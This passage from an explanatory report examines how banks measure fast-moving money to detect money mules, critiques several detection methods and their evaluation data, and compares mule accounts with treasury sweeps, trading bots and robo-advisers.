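In effect, MonLAD counts how many times an account's pass-through ratio returns to about 1. If this count of balanced states nearly equals the number of incoming payments, the owner forwards each payment as it comes. If there are many incoming payments but few balanced states, the owner lets the money build up before sending it on, much as a funnel account does.

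The tolerance of 10,000 stops launderers from escaping the count by leaving a little money behind. The low point resets each time, so a mule can leave up to 10,000 in every cycle and still reach a balanced state. Because the tolerance is a fixed sum rather than a percentage, a mule who keeps 10% of a 50,000 deposit (5,000) is counted, but one who keeps 10% of a 200,000 deposit (20,000) is not. An account that handles only small sums may never enter the waiting state.

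MonLAD compares each account's counts with those of other accounts and flags the most extreme, without learning from known mules. This is useful when a bank has few confirmed cases, but it also means the method would probably flag some accounts even at a bank with no mules.

#### The one-hour window

Many legitimate accounts also empty regularly. Sun, Feng and colleagues mention people who repay their credit cards or move money after payday, and company accounts used for frequent settlement. Over a long enough period, these customers accumulate as many balanced states as a mule who was active for a day.

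A second version of the method, MonLAD-W, counts balanced states within each hour and uses the highest hourly count. This distinguishes accounts that the original method could not tell apart. In one example, two accounts had each reached eight balanced states, but one emptied about every half-day, while the other emptied repeatedly within an hour, taking less than five minutes each time. Their highest hourly counts were one and seven, respectively.

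This design handles clock hours better than CubeFlow handles its slices, because the residual carries over from one hour to the next. Money that arrives at 10:55 and leaves at 11:05 still produces a balanced state in the second hour, but so does money that arrived three days earlier. A count of one therefore doesn't show how long the money stayed, and only repeated emptying within the hour implies speed. A mule who forwards one large payment within two minutes of receiving it has the same count as someone who pays off a credit card.

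#### How well it worked

Sun, Feng and colleagues ran MonLAD on 47.44 million transfers among 8.77 million accounts, recorded by an anonymous bank from 7 to 13 August 2017. Investigators had manually verified that 12 of the accounts took part in laundering, and MonLAD flagged all 12. No other accounts were labelled, so MonLAD's recall and precision on real mules are unknown.

The dates and the number of verified accounts match those in Li and colleagues' data, and these are quite possibly the same 12 middle accounts. CubeFlow's test on real laundering also involved a group of 4, 12 and 2 accounts, so the real-world evidence for all three methods may come largely from one laundering ring.

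For a more controlled test, Sun, Feng and colleagues removed every real account that MonLAD flagged as suspicious, then inserted 200 artificial mule accounts into the bank's records. For accounts that collect many payments before forwarding them, MonLAD's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 68% higher than the other methods' scores. But the removal also took out the honest customers most likely to cause false alarms, so the result probably overstates how precise MonLAD would be in a bank.

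They also applied it to a week of payments on WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, and checked 30 of the most suspicious accounts against the owners' profiles. All 30 were suspected launderers, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm that they laundered money. The check also provides little evidence about less extreme accounts, where most of the difficult decisions would be.

### Matching payments one by one

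Climaco's 2026 method pairs each incoming payment with an outgoing one in the same currency that follows within 1,000 Ethereum blocks, or about three and a half hours. Both payments must be at least $5,000, and the smaller must be at least 99% of the larger. An address needs three such pairs to count as a pass-through address.

Sometimes several pairings are possible. If payments of $100 and $101 come in and payments of $100 and $101 go out, all four combinations satisfy the 99% rule (leaving aside the $5,000 minimum). Climaco uses an algorithm that chooses the largest possible set of pairs and, if several sets are equally large, the one with the closest amounts. No payment can belong to two pairs at the same address, so the method cannot count one deposit twice.

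Climaco followed payments outward from an Ethereum address under US sanctions for up to four steps and collected 49,921 transfers from August 2022 to April 2023. The method found 283 pass-through addresses and 3,510 pairs of transfers, 74% of which had identical amounts. The network formed by these pairs contained five more sanctioned addresses.

Climaco considers the network consistent with a coordinated operation because 98.3% of its addresses are connected. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transfers were collected by following connections from a single address. There is also no list of innocent addresses for calculating a false-alarm rate.

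The strict conditions make each match easy for an investigator to check, but they are easy to avoid. A mule who keeps a 10% cut never reaches 99%, and neither does one who receives $10,000 and sends it on in two payments of $5,000. CubeFlow would detect both if the payments fell within one slice, because it compares totals.

Only three of the 283 pass-through addresses were smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain. Climaco infers from this that smart contracts did little of the forwarding. The other 280 addresses may still have been automated, because a trading bot can control an ordinary address as easily as a person can.

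### Following money through several accounts

A single account's ratio shows that money moved on, but not where it went. Tariq and Hassani (2023), in *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions*, linked payments into chains using 1.1 billion transactions from five Dutch banks. They linked two payments if the receiver of the first made the second within a set time. Most such sequences are coincidences, so Tariq and Hassani kept only the links between payments that tended to follow one another, which reduced the number of links from 25 billion to 2.3 billion.

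Tariq and Hassani then looked for suspicious groups of payments. In one test, they calculated the share of the money sent by the first accounts that reached the last ones, in effect a pass-through ratio for the whole chain, and checked whether it fell within a certain range. They kept the range and the time limit secret so that criminals could not adapt to them. They judged the method by how many accounts meeting their own criteria it found, so its success with confirmed launderers is unknown.

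*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) describes a method that carries amounts forward over as many as five steps. At each step, the amount carried is the smaller of the new payment and the amount carried so far. If Ann sends Ben $10,000, Ben sends Carl $8,000 and Carl sends Dana $50,000, the amount carried from Ann to Dana is $8,000. This applies FlowScope's "smaller total" to each link in a chain. One version also requires the payments to happen in order.

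The cap applies to each payment separately, which appears to allow double counting. If Ben receives $10,000 from Ann and sends $8,000 each to Carl and Dana, both payments are below the cap, but together they carry forward $16,000, at least $6,000 of which must have come from elsewhere.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks*, avoid this by calculating the most money that could have moved from a set of suspected sources to a set of suspected destinations, given the order of payments. At every moment, an intermediate account can have sent no more than it has received. In one small example, 7 units could flow from source to destination when the order was ignored, but only 2 when it was taken into account. They worked with Grab, a Southeast Asian payments company, and report that accounting for the order raised detection accuracy from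 64.93% to 82.39%.

Ahmad and Deodhar give some idea of how many mules a bank misses by looking only at totals. They trained two kinds of model on five years of Indian bank data. The first kind used each account's own details and totals, including the split between incoming and outgoing money. The second also used individual payments and the accounts linked by shared payees, addresses or postcodes. Of 373 mules held back for testing, the three models of the first kind detected between 222 and 236, while their own network model detected 337 with a similar false-alarm rate.

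Pass-through chains alone may not explain all of the difference, because shared addresses and the timing of payments may have helped as much. Models that used totals also did very well on the most obvious cases. Among the 100 accounts each model ranked as most suspicious, they were right 96 to 99 times, compared with 92 times for the network model.

### The perimeter

The pass-through ratio depends on the perimeter, the set of accounts counted together as one owner's. Only payments that cross the perimeter count as money in or out. If a bank calculates the ratio for a single account, it counts a transfer to the customer's own brokerage account as money out, even though the customer still owns the money.

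Suppose a woman receives a salary of $5,000, moves $4,000 to her brokerage account the same day and spends $900 during the month. Money out of her current account is $4,900, so the ratio is 0.98. If the perimeter includes both accounts, the $4,000 transfer no longer counts and the ratio is 900 divided by 5,000, or 0.18. The first ratio suggests a conduit, even though she saves most of her pay.

If she then buys shares with the $4,000, the cash leaves the wider perimeter too and the ratio returns to 0.98. It stays at 0.18 only if the bank counts the shares as money she still has. When the bank sets the perimeter, it therefore has to decide what counts as the owner's money as well as whose accounts to include. The perimeter also affects turnover and dwell time, because a transfer between a person's own accounts ends one stay and begins another unless both accounts are inside it.

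Climaco's network shows how much the perimeter can matter. Its 1,624 core addresses sent one another $1.04 billion in stablecoins, which are digital tokens worth about a dollar each. They received $410 million from outside and sent out $379 million. If each address is counted separately, inflow totals about $1.45 billion and the ratio is 0.98. If one owner controlled all the addresses, the $1.04 billion would be internal transfers, so the true inflow would be $410 million and the ratio 0.93.

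A perimeter can also be too wide. If a bank wrongly treated two mules at the same address as one customer, the calculation would omit payments between them. The pair would look like a conduit only when the money left the second account.

A bank often cannot draw the perimeter correctly because it sees only the transactions that involve its own accounts. Even with data from five banks, Tariq and Hassani had to decide whether to count each account, parent company or ultimate owner as one unit, and they note that matching owners to accounts remains a big challenge. Their 2026 paper leaves hidden common ownership to future work. The saver can clear up a false alarm by showing that she owns the brokerage account, but a launderer who controls several accounts has good reason to hide that control.

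## How banks use these measures and how well they find mules

American bank examiners describe fast-moving money in words rather than numbers. Their list of warning signs, FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*, includes a customer who receives many small transfers, cheques or money orders and "almost immediately" wires "all or most" of the money to another city or country. The activity must also be inconsistent with the customer's business or history.

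"Almost immediately" implies a short dwell time and "all or most" implies a high pass-through ratio, but each bank has to set its own thresholds. The list has more than a hundred other entries, and few of them concern speed. One of the few describes a customer who makes large deposits and withdrawals soon after opening an account and then closes it or stops using it. None of these signs is evidence of a crime by itself, so FFIEC treats them all as reasons to look more closely.

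American guidance changed in 2026, but apparently not on this point. On 19 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), which gave the Treasury 60 days to warn banks about people without permission to work in the United States and about their employers. FinCEN's *Joint Advisory on Non-Work Authorized Populations and Their Employers* (2026) followed on 5 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the advisory's 18 red flags focus on matters such as identity numbers, payroll, shell companies and large or repeated cash withdrawals, and many come from a 2023 notice on payroll tax evasion in construction.

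In November FinCEN proposed a further rule that would let banks ask about the immigration status of a company's owners, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14406 Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*. These changes give banks more reason to check who a customer is, but do little to settle how quickly money must move through an account to be considered suspicious.

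### Turning the wording into a rule

Oracle supplies banks with monitoring software that includes a rule called Rapid Movement of Funds. According to Oracle's *Supported Scenarios (System Recommended Thresholds)*, the rule flags new and established accounts that move money in and out within a period the bank chooses. It can also compare the amount or speed of these transfers with the account's balance or net worth.

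Comparing outgoing money with the account balance is a form of balance turnover, and it can give a very different result from comparing it with net worth. For example, if a customer with an average balance of $1,000 and a net worth of $500,000 receives $50,000 and forwards it, the outgoing money is 50 times the balance but only a tenth of the net worth.

An Oracle user guide includes sample settings for a custom rule that appears to be of this kind. The settings show what a bank has to specify, but the values illustrate the file format and are not recommendations.

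| Examiners' description | Oracle's sample settings |
|---|---|
| "Almost immediately" | Payments over the past 14 days, checked every 7 days |
| "All or most" of the money | A minimum percentage of 80% |
| Many small deposits | At least one incoming payment and a minimum amount of 0.01 |
| Sent to another city or country | No condition |
| Inconsistent with the customer's business or history | No condition |

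The percentage presumably means that money out must be at least 80% of money in. If so, the sample has the same cut-off as FlowScope.

Fourteen days is long compared with the 15 minutes in which more than a quarter of the money left the Lloyds mule accounts. The conditions cover both a mule who forwards a deposit in 40 minutes and a worker who is paid every two weeks and spends 90% of each paycheck. With a minimum amount of 0.01, the rule would flag an enormous number of households. A bank that used it would have to raise the minimum, and the size of payments would then affect who gets flagged at least as much as their speed.

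Each weekly check covers two weeks, so the windows overlap, and any deposit and withdrawal less than a week apart will fall together in at least one of them. This avoids the boundary problem of CubeFlow's separate time slices. However, up to a week can pass before the software looks at a payment. Less than 15% of the money in the Lloyds accounts was still there after a day, so this rule would usually identify a mule after the money had gone. The bank could still report the customer and close the account.

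A mule who knew the settings could avoid being flagged by keeping each deposit for more than 14 days or leaving more than a fifth of it in the account, but the bank could then freeze the money still there.

### Where the thresholds come from

Oracle's guide also describes how its software can suggest minimum amounts. For each type of customer, the software samples the monthly totals of 1% of customers or 25,000 customers, whichever is larger. It discards extreme values, fits a statistical model to the rest and uses the model to simulate a whole customer population. It then treats any total below the 85th percentile as unsuspicious.

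Above that level, the software looks for a jump, a point where the next total in order is much larger than the one before. The search range depends on how risky the bank considers the customer:

- **High risk:** the 85th to 90th percentile.
- **Medium risk:** the 90th to 95th percentile.
- **Regular risk:** the 95th to 99.9th percentile.

This procedure needs no information about mules and only finds customers who move unusually large sums for their type. Small choices in preparing the data can also change how many customers it finds. If the bank discards the highest 5% of totals, the 95th percentile of what remains is roughly the 90th percentile of the original data, so about twice as many customers exceed it.

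For Rapid Movement of Funds, the software bases its suggestions on the total amount and number of payments. The bank's specialists presumably have to choose the number of days. Oracle acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for making these choices, so two banks using the same rule could flag very different customers.

### OCBC's statistical model

A rule usually applies a few fixed thresholds, while a statistical model can weigh hundreds of weak signs together. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the Singapore bank OCBC, reports what happened when the bank tried such a model.

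They gave the model 280 features, or measurements, of each customer. These included ages, numbers of accounts, links to other customers, and payment totals and credit-to-debit ratios over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. A credit-to-debit ratio calculated from amounts is money in divided by money out, the inverse of the pass-through ratio. The model, called LightGBM, consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

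Some of the features with "velocity" in their names compare a customer's activity over the past week with the past 180 days, rather than measuring turnover or the number of payments in an hour. If the calculation divides the one-week total by the 180-day total, a customer with steady payments scores about 0.04, and one whose payments all happened in the past week scores 1. This is useful for detecting a change in how an account is used, but an account that has always forwarded money within minutes would look steady.

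#### More alerts, and better ones

The bank's earlier system consisted of five reports based on rules. Analysts confirmed 61% of its alerts as mules, compared with 89% for the new model. The number of alerts also rose, from 211 to 302 a month. If both percentages apply to those totals, analysts went from about 129 confirmed mules a month to about 269. (Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues say that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week in December 2025, so the second figure may be too low.)

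This is impressive for a system in daily use, where each false alarm takes up the time of one of three full-time analysts. But the 61% combines all five reports, and the old rules also used customer profiles and networks, in addition to transaction velocity and ratios of money in to money out. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well speed or the pass-through ratio alone would identify mules.

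The 89% measures precision. Zhang and colleagues also report 82% recall and 91% precision in a separate test on past cases, but the test included only customers whom analysts had reviewed. Each week the model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100. Any mules among the unreviewed customers would not count as missed, so the bank's true recall is unknown and could be much lower.

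Precision also tends to be higher in a group that already consists mostly of mules. The original labelled data had 1,680 mules and 496 customers whom the bank had cleared. A detector that flagged all of them would have had 77% precision and 100% recall. If the December test cases had a similar mix, 91% precision is only 14 percentage points better than flagging everyone.

#### What the model relied on

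Zhang and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered using SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for each customer among the features that raised or lowered it. The three features with the largest average effect were the customer's age, the number of accounts the customer had opened and the number of days since the most recent opening. None of these was based on payments, and together they accounted for 19.5% of the total effect.

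Older customers scored as riskier, perhaps because criminals find them easier to recruit. Having very few or very many accounts also raised the score. The next 12 features all described payments and accounted for another 26.5%. Credit-to-debit ratios over all four windows were among the strongest of these.

The pass-through ratio may still be at least as good a sign as a customer's age. A customer has only one age, but the model had several ratios that contain much of the same information. SHAP may divide the credit among them, so each looks weaker than a single ratio would. The best evidence would come from retraining the model without any ratios and measuring how many mules it then missed, which Zhang and colleagues do not report doing.

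The shortest window was seven days, so we can't tell from the results whether measuring speed within a day would have helped. The bank also used features for "pass-through frequency and amount", but Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated them.

One of their conclusions contradicts their own scores, at least for this model. They write that low activity and small incoming amounts made the scores negative, which in their system means lower risk, yet they infer that inactive accounts are "a stronger mule signal" than very active accounts.

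The remark may reflect the experience of the analysts, who told Zhang and colleagues that some high-risk customers had moved little money when the model flagged them but often began suspicious activity within a few weeks. An account with little activity can therefore belong to a future mule, even if the low activity is not why the model flagged it.

### The Indian bank data

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, part of India's central bank, has published a much larger set of labelled accounts. Ahmad and Deodhar used 94,063 of them, of which 2,488 (2.6%) belonged to confirmed mules. They set aside 15% of the accounts to test their models.

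The network model found 337 of 373 mules, a recall of 90.3%. It also flagged 68 of 13,737 accounts without a mule label, a false-alarm rate of 0.50%. Its precision was 83.2%, but this would be lower in a bank where mules are rarer.

The three models without network data were built from decision trees and used 58 features per account. Ahmad and Deodhar call LightGBM the best of the three. It found the fewest mules (222) but had the best balance of precision and recall, with 58 false alarms against 88 for XGBoost.

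The tree models do well among the 100 highest-ranked accounts but fall behind the network model further down the list. About 340 of the network model's top 500 accounts were mules, compared with about 281 for each tree model. A team that can investigate only 100 accounts would gain nothing from the network model, but one that can investigate 500 would find about 60 more mules with it.

#### Why the network model did better

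Part of the network model's advantage came from using more of the network around each account. An earlier version sampled at most 32 neighbours at each of the second and third steps away from an account. It scored 0.746 on the test accounts, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect precision at every level of recall. That was only slightly better than the tree models, which scored between 0.721 and 0.733. Raising the limits to 512 neighbours at the second step and 128 at the third increased the network model's score to 0.815.

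The tree models may also have had a poor version of the pass-through ratio. Their features included the split between incoming and outgoing money, apparently over an account's whole visible history. Over such a long window, the ratio is close to 1 for almost every account. A fairer test would give the models separate ratios for an hour, a day and a week.

A model that ranks accounts more accurately does not always catch more mules. Ahmad and Deodhar tried a second network model, RelGNN, which ranked accounts more accurately overall, with a score of 0.860. But they had to choose each model's threshold using accounts outside the test, and RelGNN's threshold proved too strict, so it found only 295 mules in the test. A bank faces the same difficulty whenever its customers' behaviour changes after it sets a threshold.

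#### Neither turnover nor dwell time

Ahmad and Deodhar removed account balances before training, presumably because a balance recorded after an investigation could have revealed whether the account was a mule. Without balances, none of the models could calculate turnover directly. The network model had the date of each payment, so it could have learned to recognise money that leaves soon after it arrives. Ahmad and Deodhar think the order of payments probably helped, but they did not measure how much.

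Zhang and colleagues do not test turnover or dwell time separately either. The two studies show that banks can find many known mules by combining payment patterns with information about customers and their connections, but not how many they would find with turnover or dwell time alone.

The Indian results are also uncertain because Ahmad and Deodhar cut off the histories of mule and innocent accounts differently. They ended a mule account's history the day before the bank flagged the account, to keep the effects of an investigation out of the models' data. Other accounts had no flag date, so their histories ended the day before their last transaction. Every innocent account therefore had at least one transaction after its cutoff, while a mule account may already have stopped transacting.

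A model might learn to recognise this difference, which would not exist when a bank scores all its customers on the same day. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that their choice of date could affect the results and recommend using one that doesn't depend on an account's own activity. The problem affects all the models, so it casts more doubt on the 90.3% than on the advantage of using a network.

### MuleTrack's weekly states

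Jambhrunkar and colleagues designed MuleTrack for India's instant-payment system, UPI, and published it in 2025. It follows how an account changes from week to week. As Ahmad and Deodhar describe it, MuleTrack assigns each week to one of a few predefined states, then uses a Markov model to estimate how likely each state is to follow another.

Such a model could help because one high-velocity week is little evidence that an account belongs to a mule, but three in a row are fairly strong evidence. For example, suppose that after a high-velocity week, mules have another one 60% of the time and other customers 10% of the time. Once an account has had one such week, the probability of two more in a row is 36% for a mule (0.6 × 0.6) and 1% for any other customer (0.1 × 0.1).

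Ahmad and Deodhar borrowed the idea to illustrate how two accounts, one of them a mule's, behaved over 24 weeks. They measured each account's relative velocity and credit share every week and compared them with the whole population, divided into tenths. The mule's account alternated between high-velocity weeks and weeks when money moved mostly in one direction, with short dormant periods, and ended with a long run of high-velocity weeks. The other account was in the normal state for most weeks.

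These are only two accounts, and Ahmad and Deodhar did not use the states to detect mules, so the picture is not evidence of MuleTrack's accuracy. It does suggest why a single week would be a poor test. If "high velocity" means the top tenth of all weeks, a tenth of all weeks must qualify, whatever customers do. Mules hold 2.6% of the accounts in the Indian data, so even if they spent every week in the top tenth, and all accounts had the same number of weeks, about three-quarters of the high-velocity weeks would belong to other customers.

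Credit share is a weak measure for fast mules because it depends on which day the money arrives. If $5,000 arrives on Tuesday and leaves on Wednesday, incoming money is half of the week's total, which looks normal. If it arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, the share is 100% in one week and zero in the next, which looks extreme. The velocity measure is needed to catch the mules that credit share misses.

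### What the labels leave out

All the recall and precision figures depend on labels that mark which accounts belong to mules. OCBC's labels come from police orders to seize money and from its own analysts' decisions. India's come from past investigations. In both cases, someone had to suspect a customer before that customer could be confirmed as a mule.

This matters especially for measures of speed because banks have long used them to decide whom to investigate. Suppose a bank has 100 mules who forward money quickly and 100 who forward it slowly. Its old rules lead investigators to 80 of the fast mules and 10 of the slow ones. The bank then tests a new detector that flags every fast mule and no slow ones.

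| | Fast mules | Slow mules | All mules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bank | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| In the bank's labels | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Flagged by the new detector | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The detector finds 100 of the 200 mules, a recall of 50%, but measured against the labels it appears to find 80 of 90, or 89%. The labels also count the 20 newly discovered fast mules as false alarms, so they can overstate a detector's recall while understating its precision. Training on these labels would reinforce the error, because the model would learn that slow accounts are nearly always innocent.

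Ahmad and Deodhar raise this problem themselves. They treated every account without a mule label as innocent, so their models learned to classify any undiscovered mule ring as normal. Some of their 68 false alarms may have been mules the banks had missed.

Zhang and colleagues added unlabelled customers to their training data until it had five supposed non-mules for every mule. If they kept all 1,680 mules, they needed about 8,400 non-mules, and the bank had investigated and cleared only 496 of these. Most of the unlabelled customers are surely innocent, but the model had no way to learn from any who were mules.

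The analysts' decisions may also depend on the scoring model. OCBC uses a language model to write a short explanation of each alert, and instructs it to list "red flags" that explain the customer's score, without asking for innocent explanations. An analyst who has just read several red flags may be more likely to confirm an uncertain case, which would raise the 89%. The bank then retrains the scoring model on the analysts' decisions, so mistakes can carry over into later versions.

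Those explanations can be wrong about these measures. When OCBC tested three language models on 20 confirmed cases, incorrect interpretations of the credit-to-debit ratio were among the most common errors. Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanations may influence analysts, and the bank has people check the explanations from time to time. A more convincing test would have some analysts judge the same alerts without seeing the score or the explanation.

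A label can correctly identify a suspicious customer even when the reason for suspicion has nothing to do with the rule that raised the alert. Oracle's *Evaluating and Improving Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2023) argues that most of the useful alerts banks rely on to adjust rules such as Rapid Movement of Funds did not result from the activity the rule is meant to find. For example, an analyst might have reported a customer because of a newspaper article. Oracle gives no figures and is selling an alternative, but the problem is plausible. If a bank adjusts its speed thresholds to catch such customers, the new thresholds may have little to do with forwarding money.

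Methods that need no labels, such as MonLAD, avoid learning these errors, but the bank still needs confirmed cases to know how well they work. Oracle's software instead simulates a launderer by training an AI agent, through trial and error, to move a target sum through accounts at the bank without causing an alert. If the agent's target is $100,000 and it moves $35,000 before the first alert, the bank's rules score 65 out of 100.

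Oracle's test runs a bank's rules against an agent that tries to avoid them. Past cases are less suited to this because they may leave out people who avoided detection. But a rule that flagged every customer would score nearly 100, so the bank also has to estimate how many alerts its honest customers would cause. The agent can use only the accounts, payment methods and sums the bank gives it. If its training fails, Oracle advises the bank to draw no conclusions from the score.

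## Trading bots, treasury sweeps and robo-advisers

Honest customers are most likely to trigger a rule that flags fast-moving money when they move money quickly on purpose. Companies empty their subsidiaries' accounts every evening, trading programs buy and sell within minutes, and payroll firms pass their clients' money on to employees. A bank looking for an AI that is accumulating money would have to distinguish it from these customers and from money mules.

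How much trading bots, treasury sweeps and robo-advisers resemble money mule accounts depends on which institution is measuring. A bank can see a corporate customer's nightly transfers, but not the activity inside a trader's brokerage account.

### Treasury sweeps

A large company often has a separate bank account for each subsidiary or shop. Cash left in those accounts overnight is of little use to the company, especially if head office is borrowing. A treasury sweep automatically moves the spare cash to a central account, a practice bankers call cash concentration.

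The strictest treasury sweeps use zero-balance accounts. According to DBS's *Sweeping/ Zero Balance Account (ZBA)*, the bank empties a company's operating accounts into a master account at the close of business every day. Oracle's *Zero Balance* describes software that can also do this during the day. A one-way sweep only collects money, while a two-way sweep also tops up overdrawn accounts.

Suppose a subsidiary receives $50,000 from customers every day, spread evenly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and the bank empties the account at 6 p.m. The money stays for five hours on average. Over 30 days, $1.5 million leaves an account with an average balance of about $10,400, so turnover is 144 and the pass-through ratio is 1. The account that forwarded $3,000 every afternoon had a turnover of 180, a dwell time of four hours and the same ratio, so these measures can barely distinguish the two.

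The subsidiary's pass-through ratio would be 1 even if its business were failing, because an account that starts and ends the day empty must pay out what it receives. If the subsidiary receives $50,000 and pays its suppliers $70,000, a two-way sweep adds the missing $20,000, and the ratio is still 1. The ratio shows only that the customer has a zero-balance account.

A chain of shops can also look like a set of funnel accounts. Each shop's account receives many deposits in one town, some of them in cash, and the whole sum goes to head office the same evening. MonLAD would count many incoming payments and one balanced state a day, as it would for a funnel account. DBS's *Cash Concentration* mentions sweeps across borders, so the money may also leave the country every night.

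Some sweeps leave a balance in the account. Regions Bank's *Zero balance accounts* says a company can choose a target amount and sweep only the excess. The table shows the effect of a $20,000 target, as well as a group of 20 such subsidiaries that together take in $1 million a day, pay out $900,000 and hold $10 million on average.

| Perimeter | Turnover in 30 days | Implied dwell time | Pass-through ratio |
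|---|---|---|---|
| One subsidiary, emptied each evening | 144 | 5 hours | 1 |
| One subsidiary with a $20,000 target | 49 | 15 hours | 1 |
| The whole group | 2.7 | 11 days | 0.9 |

When a bank measures the whole corporate group instead of one subsidiary, turnover and dwell time look ordinary. The pass-through ratio changes much less, because most companies spend nearly all they earn within a month or so. A bank that recalculated the ratio for the parent to clear the subsidiary would still get a figure typical of a conduit.

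The timing also depends on how the bank treats deposits that have not yet cleared. DBS cannot sweep money on hold, such as funds from a recent cheque, so some money stays in the account overnight. KeyBank's *ZBA/KeyTrac Complete User Guide* says the bank's sweep moves uncleared money too. The same shop would therefore have a longer dwell time at DBS than at KeyBank.

Notional pooling gives a company much the same benefit, but the bank leaves each subsidiary's cash where it is and offsets the balances against one another on paper. If the subsidiary in the example made no payments of its own, its turnover would then be zero instead of 144, even though its customers, takings and owner would be the same.

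Other sweeps run in different directions:

- **Paying out.** TowneBank's *Optimize Funds in a Centralized Account* describes an account that receives exactly what it needs to cover the day's payments. Money comes from one source and leaves for many payees the same day.
- **Investing.** Huntington's *Deposits & Liquidities Management Solutions* includes a sweep that moves cash above a target into money market accounts or mutual funds. If $1 million went out every evening and came back every morning for 20 business days, the account would show $20 million in each direction, although the company had spent nothing.
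- **Borrowing.** Huntington also offers a sweep that draws on a company's credit line when it needs cash and repays the loan when it has some to spare. The bank itself is on the other side of these payments.

A bank that runs a sweep knows what the transfers are for, because the customer signed up for the service. But DBS notes that most treasury management systems, which companies use to manage their cash, can also run sweeps. If a company's own system sends the money to a master account at another bank, the first bank sees the customer wire out the day's receipts every evening. This kind of sweep is probably much more likely to cause a false alarm than one the bank runs itself.

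### Trading bots

A trader deposits $100,000 with a broker in January and connects a trading bot to the account. On each of the 21 trading days in March, the bot spends the full $100,000 on shares, sells them, and repeats this until it has done it fifty times. Its purchases total $5 million a day and $105 million for the month, but no money enters or leaves the brokerage account in March, and the trader's bank has a record only of the January transfer. Turnover measured from payments is therefore zero, and dwell time and the pass-through ratio cannot be calculated because both formulas divide by zero.

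The broker could instead count every purchase as money out and every sale as money in. The bot would then turn over the account's value 50 times a day, or once every 7.8 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading session, with a pass-through ratio of about 1. The same account shows no activity if shares count as money the trader still has, but appears to move money faster than most mule accounts if they don't.

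#### How long fast traders hold on

*The "double" square-root law* (2025), a study of trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, reports that trading horizons range from decades for pension funds to less than a second for market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studied more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, over four days in May 2010. It looked for accounts that traded a lot but ended up owning little. One condition was that an account's end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of the contracts it had traded. This is in effect a pass-through test, applied to contracts instead of money. If an account starts the day with no position, the smaller of its purchases and sales must be at least 90% of the larger.

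Another condition limited how much an account's position could vary during the day. Kirilenko and colleagues called the 16 busiest accounts that met their conditions high-frequency traders. About 15 were active on a typical day before the crash, and they accounted for 34% of trading volume.

On those days, the high-frequency traders together shed about 0.5% of their position per second. At that rate, they would shed half of it in about 140 seconds. By comparison, mules in the Lloyds data took between 15 minutes and an hour to move half of their money.

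Little's law gives a similar figure. Traders exchanged about 2.4 million contracts a day. The high-frequency traders bought roughly 820,000 of these, and their combined position never exceeded about 4,000, so the average contract stayed with the group for at most about two minutes of the 405-minute session. Individual traders may have held contracts for longer, because one trader's purchases cancel out another's sales in the combined position.

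Each contract was worth about $50,000, so the group bought about $41 billion worth a day. Very little of this would have appeared in bank accounts, because futures traders put up collateral and settle their gains and losses instead of paying the full value of what they trade.

These measurements are old and describe a few exceptional accounts. *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026) reports slower trading by institutions in three stocks. The median trader's average "trading duration", apparently the time between opening and closing a position, was 2.4 to 2.8 hours, and for the fastest 5% it was under 21 minutes. In two of the stocks, these fast traders' orders lasted less than a millisecond on average.

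A trader can evidently react in a millisecond and still hold a position for several minutes. Other researchers define high-frequency traders by reaction time alone. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, sorts participants in European index futures by how quickly they respond to a trade. Its high-frequency traders aim to respond in a few microseconds, and the fastest group in less than one. Reaction time doesn't indicate how long a trader's money stays in one place, so "high-frequency" in a customer's file is a poor guide to dwell time.

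#### Bots on a blockchain

Every purchase on a public blockchain appears as a transfer that anyone can see, whereas a broker's records are private. For *Demystifying Solana Bots*, Zheng, Lo and colleagues (2026) collected 44 million transactions that 200 bot addresses submitted in October 2025 on Solana, a low-fee blockchain.

In one of these transactions, a bot paid 3.549 wrapped SOL, a token that tracks Solana's own currency, for 23,899.845 units of a token called PAYAI. It sold the same amount of PAYAI on another exchange for 3.561 wrapped SOL, a profit of about 0.3%. Because both trades were in the same transaction, the PAYAI had a dwell time of zero, and its pass-through ratio was exactly 1. A rule like Climaco's, which pairs equal payments in the same currency, would match the two PAYAI transfers if they were large enough. Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 addresses from three groups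 of bots, and 37 of them traded in loops like this.

To find out whom the bots really paid, Zheng and colleagues excluded money that returned within the same transaction, transfers to a bot's own addresses and transfers to the exchanges' own pools. These exclusions are sensible, but they rely on public labels, so they miss any address whose owner nobody has identified.

Many bots are not especially fast. The largest group, with 102 addresses, submitted one transaction every 17 minutes on average, and none of the 15 addresses sampled from it traded in loops. Another group submitted more than one transaction a second, but at 73% of its addresses fewer than a fifth of transactions succeeded. A failed transaction moves nothing but the fee, so a velocity check that counted attempts would greatly overstate how much money these bots moved.

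### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an automated investment service. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin*, it usually collects information about clients' goals, income and risk tolerance, then creates and manages a portfolio for them. Many use exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares or bonds.

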